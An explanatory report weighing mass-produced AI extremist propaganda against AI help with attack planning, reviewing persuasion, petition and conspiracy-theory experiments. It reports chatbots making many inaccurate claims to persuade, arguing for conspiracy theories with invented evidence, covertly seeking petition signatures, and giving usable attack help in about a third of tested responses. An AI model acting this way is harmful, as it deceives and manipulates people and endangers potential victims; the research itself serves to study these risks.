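# Is mass-produced AI propaganda a larger extremism risk than rare operational instructions?

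## What exactly is being compared?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write, translate and answer questions in ordinary language. Extremists use them too. A supporter of a violent movement can use a model to write propaganda in bulk, and someone who wants to carry out an attack can ask it for practical help. Both uses could lead to more violence, in very different ways, and governments and AI companies have to decide which deserves more of their attention.

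Suppose a supporter of an extremist movement has a model write a thousand posts blaming a minority for a town's housing shortage. Tens of thousands of people scroll past them. Most feel nothing, but some become slightly more hostile, and nobody could work out afterwards which post caused it. Now suppose a man who has already decided to attack people spends an evening with a chatbot and ends up with a better plan than he would have made on his own. The effect of the posts is small and spread over many people, while the effect of the conversation depends on what one man does. It may lead to nothing if he loses his nerve, or to several deaths if he doesn't.

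### Opinions, support and acts

Propaganda means messages made to win people to a cause or turn them against an enemy. The messages may be true, false or a mixture, so even a genuine photograph of an atrocity can be propaganda. Recruitment messages tend to identify a problem, propose a solution, and explain who must act and why, according to *Effectiveness of Educational Programmes to Prevent and Counter Online Violent Extremist Propaganda*, the plan for a review of teaching programmes. Broadly, propaganda affects what people want to do, whereas operational instructions make them more able to carry out an attack by giving practical help with tasks such as planning it, obtaining weapons or avoiding detection.

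One person can use a model for both propaganda and instructions. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) recounts how the 16-year-old responsible for a school stabbing in Finland in May 2025 used generative AI to draft his manifesto and to prepare the attack. The manifesto counts as propaganda and the preparation as instructions.

Violent extremism is the use or active support of violence for an ideological cause. It differs from holding extreme views, which is legal in most democracies. The boundary between the two can be unclear. The EU has no legal definition of violent extremism, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), and member states classify similar incidents differently.

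Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to support or use violence for a cause. Some researchers count a change of belief as radicalization, while others require violence. Peter Neumann called this disagreement the "principal conceptual fault line" of the field, and *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* describes it as still largely unresolved. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, address it with two separate pyramids. The pyramid of opinion narrows from people who sympathise with a cause, through people who justify violence for it, to a few who feel a personal duty to act. The pyramid of action covers what people do. Each person has a place on both pyramids and can move up one without moving up the other.

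Under 1 percent of people with radical beliefs ever commit radical violence, according to *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a review of 127 studies by Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021). McCauley and Moskalenko give much the same figure in a summary from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. They add that many people take radical action without holding radical ideas. Some join because a friend or brother did and pick up the ideology later.

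An extreme opinion, support for violence, and a violent act are three different things. An experiment in which AI-written text shifts opinions measures only the first. If propaganda brought a thousand people to support violence, and they then behaved like radicals in general, fewer than ten would commit any. It is doubtful that they would behave like other radicals, because people nudged into agreement by a few posts may be much less committed than people who got there through years of grievance and a circle of militant friends. The man with the chatbot, by contrast, has already made up his mind, but nobody knows whether he will go through with it or whether the chatbot's help will make any difference.

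### Which harms count

The obvious first measure is deaths and injuries. *Global Terrorism Index 2026* records 5,582 deaths from terrorism worldwide, down 28 percent from the year before, and 2,944 attacks, down nearly 22 percent. In the European Union, Europol counted 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2025, with six deaths and at least 87 injuries. There were five deaths in 2024. A single attack that killed fifty people would exceed the EU's death toll for several such years combined, so yearly death counts are a poor guide to a new technology's effects.

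Hate crime also counts, including assaults, vandalism and harassment aimed at people because of the group they belong to. Much of it is missing from the terrorism figures because Europol's totals exclude violent extremist incidents that member states have not classed as terrorism. Threats are harmful even when no one is attacked, since they can push a councillor out of office or keep families away from a place of worship. Another harm is damage to public life, which Europol describes as a gradual erosion of social cohesion and trust.

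The result of the comparison depends on which harms are counted. Propaganda can contribute to any of them, while operational instructions mainly affect deaths and injuries, so counting only casualties will favour the view that instructions are worse. There is no accepted way to weigh a thousand threats against a death, so it is more honest to compare the two risks on casualties first and then consider the other harms separately.

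### What AI adds

Much of the harm from propaganda and attack planning would exist without chatbots. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the other sources and tools at hand. The comparison with those alternatives is important, but people often leave it out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations define the term in contradictory ways. The research institute RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute uses it only for bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, means changes from one version of a model to the next.

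*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the performance of a person with AI divided by the performance of a person without it:

*U* = (human with AI) / (human alone)

A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. The ratio is easy to misuse because it leaves out the absolute chance of success. It is 5 whether the chance rises from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent or from 10 percent to 50 percent, but the second increase would lead to far more deaths. The ratio also depends on what "alone" means. Someone with a search engine and a week to spare is a much stronger baseline than someone with no internet connection, and only the first resembles a real attacker.

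The wider idea is marginal risk, the harm that AI adds to what would have happened without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework around it for models whose parameters anyone can download. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists the framework's six steps: identify the threat, estimate the risk that exists without the models, look at existing defences, show evidence of added risk, assess how easily new defences could counter it, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little research to say how much risk the open models added. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends the same test to lawmakers and names search engines as one of the older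 technologies to compare against.

People tend to apply this test to instructions but forget to apply it to propaganda. Extremists wrote plenty of propaganda before 2022. If their audience already had more than it could read, another million posts might add very little.

### Four meanings of "larger risk"

"Larger" could refer to at least four measures of harm. Harm per item is the average harm expected from one post or one conversation. Total harm multiplies that average by the number of items. Marginal harm excludes harm that would have happened without AI. Preventable harm is the part that some available measure would stop.

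Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI-written posts lead to one death per ten million posts, and planning conversations lead to one death per thousand conversations. One conversation is then 10,000 times worse than one post. In the pair of cases at the start, which compares a thousand posts with one conversation, the conversation is still ten times worse. But if extremists put out 100 million posts in a year while 1,000 people hold such conversations, the posts lead to ten deaths and the conversations to one. At these rates, posts lead to more deaths overall once they outnumber conversations by more than 10,000 to one.

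Next, suppose that human writers would have achieved 98 percent of the posts' effect anyway, and that half of the deaths from conversations would have happened with a search engine. AI then adds 0.2 deaths through posts and 0.5 through conversations, so conversations again do more harm. But removing posts can still save more lives than refusing requests, because taking down a post stops its whole effect, including the part that a human writer could have supplied. Removing a tenth of the posts saves one life, provided nobody puts them back up. A chatbot that refuses 80 percent of the planning requests saves only 0.4, because the people it turns away can still use a search engine.

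| Meaning of "larger" | Posts | Conversations | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per item | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | Conversations |
| Total deaths | 10 | 1 | Posts |
| Deaths that AI adds | 0.2 | 0.5 | Conversations |
| Deaths that prevention averts | 1 | 0.4 | Posts |

With other inputs, one risk could be larger on every row. But the example shows that two people can agree on every number and still disagree about which risk is larger.

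### Is propaganda mild, and is practical help rare?

The usual comparison of mass-produced propaganda with rare instructions depends on two assumptions that need checking: that each item of propaganda does little harm, and that useful help with an attack seldom reaches anyone.

Propaganda can call for violence outright. In October 2025 Italian police arrested a 16-year-old who ran a messaging channel that encouraged violence against Jewish people and foreigners; an earlier search had found knives and axes. The offences Europol lists for terrorism arrests in 2025 add up to 146 for propaganda, incitement or threats and 96 for preparing or committing an attack. These figures depend on what the law forbids and what police can find. They don't measure how many readers a message influenced, and they aren't limited to cases involving AI. Much of the AI-made material that Europol describes was hate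 speech or content it calls "awful but lawful", partly because most AI tools refuse to produce anything illegal. Direct incitement is probably a small part of AI-made propaganda, but there is so much of this propaganda that the incitement may still amount to many messages.

"Rare" is harder to define, since it could mean that few people ask for help, that few models give it, or that few of those who get it go on to attack. The evidence is clearest on models. The monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 leading models for its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* and judged that about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help, so such help is not scarce. It is much less certain how many people seek it. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), describes a small but growing number of cases in which attackers or suspects allegedly consulted a chatbot, and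 adds that it remains unclear whether the chatbot gave them anything they could not have found elsewhere. Wells expects such cases to multiply simply because so many people now use chatbots in place of search engines, which would raise the count even if no attacker became more capable.

Practical help can also include help with ordinary attacks. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks in the EU in 2025, nine of them with a blade, and a person with a knife needs few instructions. Veilleux-Lepage reports the "capability floor" argument that AI's main near-term danger is lowering the minimum competence an effective attack requires. If that is right, propaganda should be compared with fairly common help with ordinary attacks. Rare help with a weapon of mass killing needs a separate comparison because it involves far fewer events and far more deaths in each.

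### Where researchers stand

Three positions recur in the literature. The first is that propaganda matters most. Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026), in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, want counterterrorism to concentrate on limiting access to propaganda, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* places propaganda and recruitment among the areas where AI will matter most. The second is that operational help is underrated. Tech Against Terrorism argues this, as do Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, and Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, who thinks AI companies' risk frameworks under-represent terrorism. The third is that neither has changed terrorism much yet. Wells argued this in September 2025 after finding little sign of a surge in extremist material or of attackers gaining new abilities.

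These positions conflict less than they appear to. Wells was judging marginal harm up to that date, whereas Cosgrove and colleagues are mostly concerned with what prevention should target. Clara Broekaert has co-written work supporting two of the positions. Three months after Wells, she and Webber described a surge in AI-assisted plots. In a separate paper on the Islamic State, she and Clarke concluded that AI only moderately worsens the likelier scenarios, propaganda and attack planning, but warned that small gains in efficiency can add up over time.

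## How persuasive is political text written by AI?

The harm from mass-produced propaganda depends partly on how much each post persuades its readers. Researchers have measured this for ordinary political topics such as wages, immigration and foreign policy. Some experiments had people read messages, and others had them talk with a chatbot.

### How a persuasion experiment works

In a persuasion experiment, researchers recruit a few thousand people, usually through a website that pays them to answer surveys. A computer randomly picks who gets a message arguing for or against a statement such as "the minimum wage should rise". The others form the control group and see nothing, or something unrelated. Everyone then says how far they agree with the statement. Because the selection was random, the two groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from small chance differences.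 If their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the message caused the difference. The size of that difference is the persuasion effect, which researchers usually give in percentage points.

In an experiment reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) asked Americans whether they agreed with the main claim of a propaganda article. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4 percent agreed, compared with 43.5 percent of those who had read one written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

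43.5 − 24.4 = 19.1 percentage points

Out of every 1,000 readers, about 435 agreed with the claim, including about 244 who would have agreed without reading the article and about 191 whom it persuaded.

Many experiments instead ask people to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 and compare the averages. If the control group averages 50 and the readers average 56, the effect is 6 points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot, so the result doesn't show that 6 percent of readers changed sides. A 19-point rise in the share of people who agree is therefore different from a 19-point shift on a scale, although reports of this research often confuse the two.

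### Single messages

Single messages are the closest match to mass-produced propaganda, because a model can write thousands of them and readers don't have to reply. Goldstein and colleagues ran an experiment with 8,221 people in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. They took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists and researchers had traced to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics. One topic was the claim that the United States had attacked Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region.

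The real propaganda did slightly better than GPT-3's, with 47.4 percent of its readers agreeing with its claims. But two of GPT-3's 18 articles didn't make the intended claim, and without them the gap was small enough to be chance. When a person improved GPT-3's instructions and kept only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 percent, higher than for the real propaganda.

So a model that is now very old could already do much of a propagandist's writing. Its advantage was mainly lower cost, since the human articles were about as persuasive. The 19-point effect probably overstates what propaganda can do on more familiar subjects. Few Americans have a settled view on Syrian oil, and the survey asked about the claim just after people had read the article.

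Effects look smaller on more familiar subjects, although the different scales make this a rough comparison. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had some of their British participants read a 200-word message on a political issue. The messages moved readers by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale when GPT-4o wrote them, and by 6.9 points when the larger GPT-4.5 did. Views of well-known politicians may be harder still to shift. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her.

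Propagandists often pretend to belong to the group they are addressing. During the 2016 US election, for instance, a Russian-backed organisation ran accounts that posed as liberal voters. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this pretence makes messages more persuasive. In the study, 4,955 Americans saw messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote some in the voice of a Democrat or a Republican and some in no particular voice, and professional political consultants wrote the rest.

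When GPT-4 wrote as a member of the reader's own party, its messages gained a little over 1 point on average, which could easily have been chance. The imitation may have been poor, since participants correctly identified the party only 46 percent of the time. But messages claiming that elections are rigged worked 4.3 points better when GPT-4 wrote as a member of the reader's own party rather than the other party, and messages against vaccine mandates worked 3.7 points better. The claim about rigged elections is the closest in this experiment to a conspiracy theory, so that result may be a better guide to extremist propaganda than the average. Even without role-play, GPT-4's messages beat the consultants' by 2 to 3 points overall, mostly because they were more persuasive for right-wing positions.

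In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policy shifted by an average of 9.74 points from before the message to after it. The AI label changed this shift by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, even though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

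The researchers tested the label under mild conditions. They chose policies that few people feel strongly about, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes, corrected the messages' factual errors, and used a label that called the AI an expert. The sample was too small to rule out a difference of a point or two. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, got much the same result in conversations about immigration, where a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that admitted to being an AI.

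Other kinds of warning seem to work. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe what the images implied. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT and found that it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. People may not mind that a machine wrote an argument but still mind being shown a fake picture or hearing from someone with an agenda. If so, a covert propagandist has more reason to hide who is behind a message than that AI wrote it.

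### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Conversation with an AI is more persuasive than a single message from it. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues had people in the UK discuss a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of one side. The three experiments included 76,977 people in total and covered 19 models and 707 issues. People rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted people's views about 50% more than a single message from the same model.

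The study mainly aimed to find out what makes a chatbot more persuasive. The table shows the effect of a conversation without each change and how much the change added.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, of the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, on models that anyone can download | 7.3 | 2.3 |
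| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

In the extra training, a second model learned to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade the participant most. This added only about 0.6 points to the leading companies' own models. But it raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of such open-weight models, and a company's safeguards do little to restrain someone who runs a model privately. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who want to promote radical ideologies could benefit.

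Personalization, which means adapting the argument to what the persuader knows about someone, added less than anything else in the table, although fears about AI propaganda often centre on it. The researchers tried three methods, some of which used people's age, gender, party and their own explanation of their views, and none added more than 1 point. If anything, this makes mass production easier, because a propagandist can send everybody the same argument with little loss of persuasive effect and doesn't have to collect anyone's data.

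The chatbots persuaded mostly by making a lot of factual claims. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to use well-known techniques, such as appeals to the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Claims were also less accurate when the model was set up to be more persuasive. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to argue with facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings could shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

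However, the false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people. One model, when told to make things up, made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly, and they wouldn't deter someone who doesn't care about the truth.

### Newer models against adverts and experts

The levers study had no human persuaders, but Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign adverts in 2025 and found them about equally persuasive. Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign advert. They raised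 the share who opposed a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advert. The minimum wage video failed to play, so the advert's figure comes from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. The conversations lasted about seven exchanges and the videos a minute or less, so some of the chatbots' lead may come from the extra time.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of the four models in the later experiment, at 18.7 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 followed at around 15, and xAI's Grok 4 came last with 11.8. The instruction to argue with facts was less reliable than the levers study had suggested. It helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0, so what makes one model persuasive may not work for another.

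Skilled human persuaders are a harder test than adverts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of them in text chats about British politics. Ordinary members of the public moved people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2. The canvassers had typically had about 10,000 conversations before the study. The strongest of these groups, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and AI beat them by 4.6 points. The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

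The debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching only reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a debater. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The limits cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

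This result applies more to conversation than to propaganda posts. Nobody is waiting for a reply while a person writes a post, so an advantage in speed doesn't make the post itself better. That fits the results for single messages, where AI roughly matched real propagandists and beat consultants by a few points. For posts, AI's main contribution is probably to produce more of them at lower cost. It could make a bigger difference in private chats, because a chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once and a recruiter can talk to only a few.

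The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The accuracy of a persuader's claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt they had been lied to, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

AI also raised more for charity than the canvassers did when participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. But changing people's opinions and getting them to act may be separate skills. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes correlated with its effects on behaviour such as signing petitions.

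### How long the effect lasts

Most of these figures come from questions people answered within minutes of the message or conversation. Effects were much smaller in follow-up surveys. In the levers study, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a little over half of the chatbot's effect on an index of immigration views remained after five weeks. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy faded at about the same rate.

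The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, between five and ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had dropped by about six-sevenths, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining AI effect is still notable because it came from a single chat with a median length of 14 minutes.

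These figures are for conversations and a video. A post that someone reads in a few seconds would presumably have a smaller lasting effect. But most propaganda relies on repeated exposure, and a follower of an extremist channel may see the same claim every day. Repetition might keep an effect from fading, or people might stop noticing the claim. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the effects of repeated conversations.

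### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign has to find its audience, whereas researchers supply one in an experiment. Chen and colleagues (2025) included the cost of finding an audience when they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign advertising. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the chatbot range in the study's published version as $48 to $75.

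The advertising figure starts from a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points in the survey. Twelve experts had estimated how much of such an effect would remain outside a survey if people saw an unskippable online video advert. Their estimates ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest estimate, 1 percent, which reduces the effect to 0.05 percentage points, or one voter persuaded for every 2,000 views. At $50 per thousand views, persuading one voter costs $100.

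Adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in 20 wins a lasting supporter, each supporter costs $74. Paying people a dollar to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting them from a survey website lowered it to $48.

The comparison depends heavily on how much the measured effects are reduced. Chen and colleagues cut the advert's measured effect to a hundredth but did not reduce the chatbot's, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how well the chatbot would do. If they had kept 14 percent of the advert's effect, the experts' median, the advert would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot. The chatbot would cost $340 or more per voter if its effect were reduced to 14 percent too. So the study gives little reason to think that chatbots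 persuade people more cheaply than adverts.

Chatbots are also harder to use at scale because people have to choose to talk to them. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message. The survey website has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so even a chatbot that talked to all of them would win only about 5,500 votes. Video adverts can reach tens of millions of people in a month without asking them to do anything. Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional methods currently scale much more easily.

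Chen and colleagues spent about five cents per conversation on running the model, and nearly all of the remaining $3.63 on getting someone to take part. AI has made the text almost free, but reaching people was always the larger expense. An extremist group that already has a large following, or whose supporters share its posts for nothing, can avoid much of that expense. Chen and colleagues didn't test that route, but they note that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than chatbots.

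### Paid attention

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from paid participants. Those in the contest with expert persuaders earned about £12 an hour. Goldstein and colleagues turned away people who failed attention checks and left out anyone who finished the survey in under three minutes. Chen and colleagues told participants to watch the adverts carefully. These are sensible ways to measure how a message affects people who take it in, but someone scrolling through a feed may not take it in at all.

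By the experts' estimates, the 6.1-point effect of GPT-4o's message would shrink to roughly 0.9 points outside a survey if 14 percent of it survives, and to roughly 0.06 points if 1 percent does. The true figure for a post could be lower still, because the experts were considering adverts that viewers cannot skip, whereas a post competes with other content and is easy to scroll past.

Conversations have a similar problem. They persuade best when they are long and full of information, and in the levers study Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through such conversations about politics unpaid. Those who would are probably unusual. Someone who spends an hour a night discussing a grievance with a chatbot, or reading an extremist channel, is at least as attentive as a paid participant. For that small group, the laboratory figures may be about right or even too low.

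## Can AI persuade people towards extremism or into action?

Propaganda can win a movement new supporters and push existing ones to act. Experiments on opinions about the minimum wage or immigration provide little evidence about whether AI can push people to act, and those opinions are far from extremist. Other researchers have studied these questions more directly by measuring what people do after talking to a chatbot, or by testing whether chatbots can change people's belief in conspiracy theories or support for political violence.

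### Petitions and donations

The best evidence on action comes from two experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots ask people to sign petitions. The 14,779 participants, all UK adults, each got one of ten real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the welfare of pigs. About four in five talked to a model told to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling, with a model. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. The researchers counted people who agreed to sign only if they then entered their name and email address on a separate page and accepted emails from the campaign.

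The persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used some newer models, two new petitions and instructions aimed more directly at action, so the larger effect has no single clear cause.

The chatbots had less effect on acts that required money or effort. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot gave 8p more on average than the control group. They could also raise money for the organisation by clicking a button up to 100 times, and they clicked 2.3 more times than the control group. The difference in clicks was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the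 child poverty petition. Signatures, donations and clicks are hard to compare exactly, but the pattern suggests that chatbots are better at persuading people to do small favours than to make an effort.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how much a chatbot changed people's minds and how many signatures it collected. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Chance could easily explain both figures, though with so few combinations to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship. The results for factual information also suggest that more persuasive chatbots don't necessarily collect more signatures. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue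 moved people's support for the petition almost three times as far as other instructions did, yet produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, facts about the issue were the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to sign, although they still added 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies did best, at 23.7.

So a study that ranks chatbots by how far they shift opinions may be a poor guide to which of them would get people to act. The two effects also came mostly from different people, with opinions changing among those who hadn't supported the petition beforehand and the extra signatures coming from those who had. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the main results, but the researchers ruled out the simplest explanation, that supporters' opinions had no room left to rise.

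This matters for extremism because a violent movement doesn't have to convert the public. If it already has thousands of inactive sympathisers, it may gain more by mobilizing a few of them than by making a million strangers slightly more hostile. Experiments that measure only opinions would miss this harm.

However, signing a petition is a very weak proxy for committing violence. Signing is legal and takes a minute, and the chatbot asks while the page is still open. Many supporters would probably have signed for anyone who asked. An attack requires someone to hurt people and risk prison or death, usually after days or weeks in which they can have doubts or a relative can notice something. Very few sympathisers of an extremist movement would do that because a chatbot asked them to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that they tested acts requiring little effort and paid people for their attention.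 Their results are better evidence about the smaller things a movement needs from its supporters, such as money and shared posts.

### Conspiracy theories

Many extremist movements blame a hidden enemy, so conspiracy theories resemble their propaganda more than most policy questions do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after a model argued for or against it.

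| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

One participant began 49 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, the participant was 99 percent sure and wrote about the need to stand up to people in power.

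The standard safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference, but an instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. In about 15 percent of the conversations with that instruction, the model didn't promote the theory at all, and often argued against it. In the rest it was still somewhat persuasive, because it could pick true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it usually argued against the theories when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can therefore build a model that resists this use, but that is little help with open-weight models.

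Most people the chatbots persuaded changed their minds only a little. In the first of the four experiments, 7 percent of people moved 40 points or more towards the conspiracy theory when the model argued for it, compared with 16 percent who moved that far away from it when the model argued against it. The new beliefs were also easy to undo. After a second conversation, in which people learned that the AI had misled them and had its false claims corrected, they believed the theory less than they had at the start. But this correction came within minutes of the first conversation, and a propagandist is unlikely to provide one.

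In the last experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it rose by about 9 percentage points, which was just within the range of chance. Gemini produced no clear change. Arguing against the theories cut the share who would post in support by 24 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. That restraint may be weaker in an extremist channel, where everybody already believes the theory and approves of posts that repeat it.

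As with the petitions, changing people's minds did not reliably get them to act. Newly persuaded people may be of limited use to a movement until something else commits them to it.

### Support for political violence

If conspiracy theories feed support for violence, talking people out of them might reduce that support. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, with one experiment just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another just after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who held conspiracy theories about the event talked to a chatbot that argued against them, read a list of known facts, or debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. In both experiments, the chatbot's arguments lowered people's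 belief in their own theories by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the debate about pets.

The 1,042 participants in the Kirk experiment then answered four questions about violence and intimidation. Two were about whether people on their side would be justified in using violence, either to advance their political goals now or if the other party won the next presidential election. The others were about whether it was acceptable to send threats to the other party's leaders, or to frighten its ordinary supporters online. Average support was 12.1 out of 100 among those who had heard the arguments, 12.0 among those who had discussed pets and 9.9 among those who had read the facts, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

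People believed the conspiracy theory less but supported violence about as much as before. This is only weak evidence that the two are unconnected, because support was already so low that it could hardly fall. The experiment also tested only reducing belief. If a chatbot had instead convinced people that their opponents had secretly arranged a murder, support for violence would have had plenty of room to rise. A few people, who matter most here, could also have scored very high despite the average of 12.

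### Do people dig in when a chatbot disagrees?

Arguing with extremists could backfire by making them more determined. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans rated how much the United States should spend on defence, talked to a chatbot that argued for more spending, argued for less or stayed neutral, and then gave a new rating. The study reports that a third of conservatives and over half of liberals resisted the chatbot that opposed their side, and that people with more extreme views could become entrenched.

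The ratings offer little support for this. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 raised their preferred spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance. Among liberals, 7 of the 62 who talked to the chatbot that argued for more spending lowered their preferred spending, a slightly smaller share than the 9 of 68 who did so after a neutral conversation. Another 23 of the 62 moved towards the chatbot's position.

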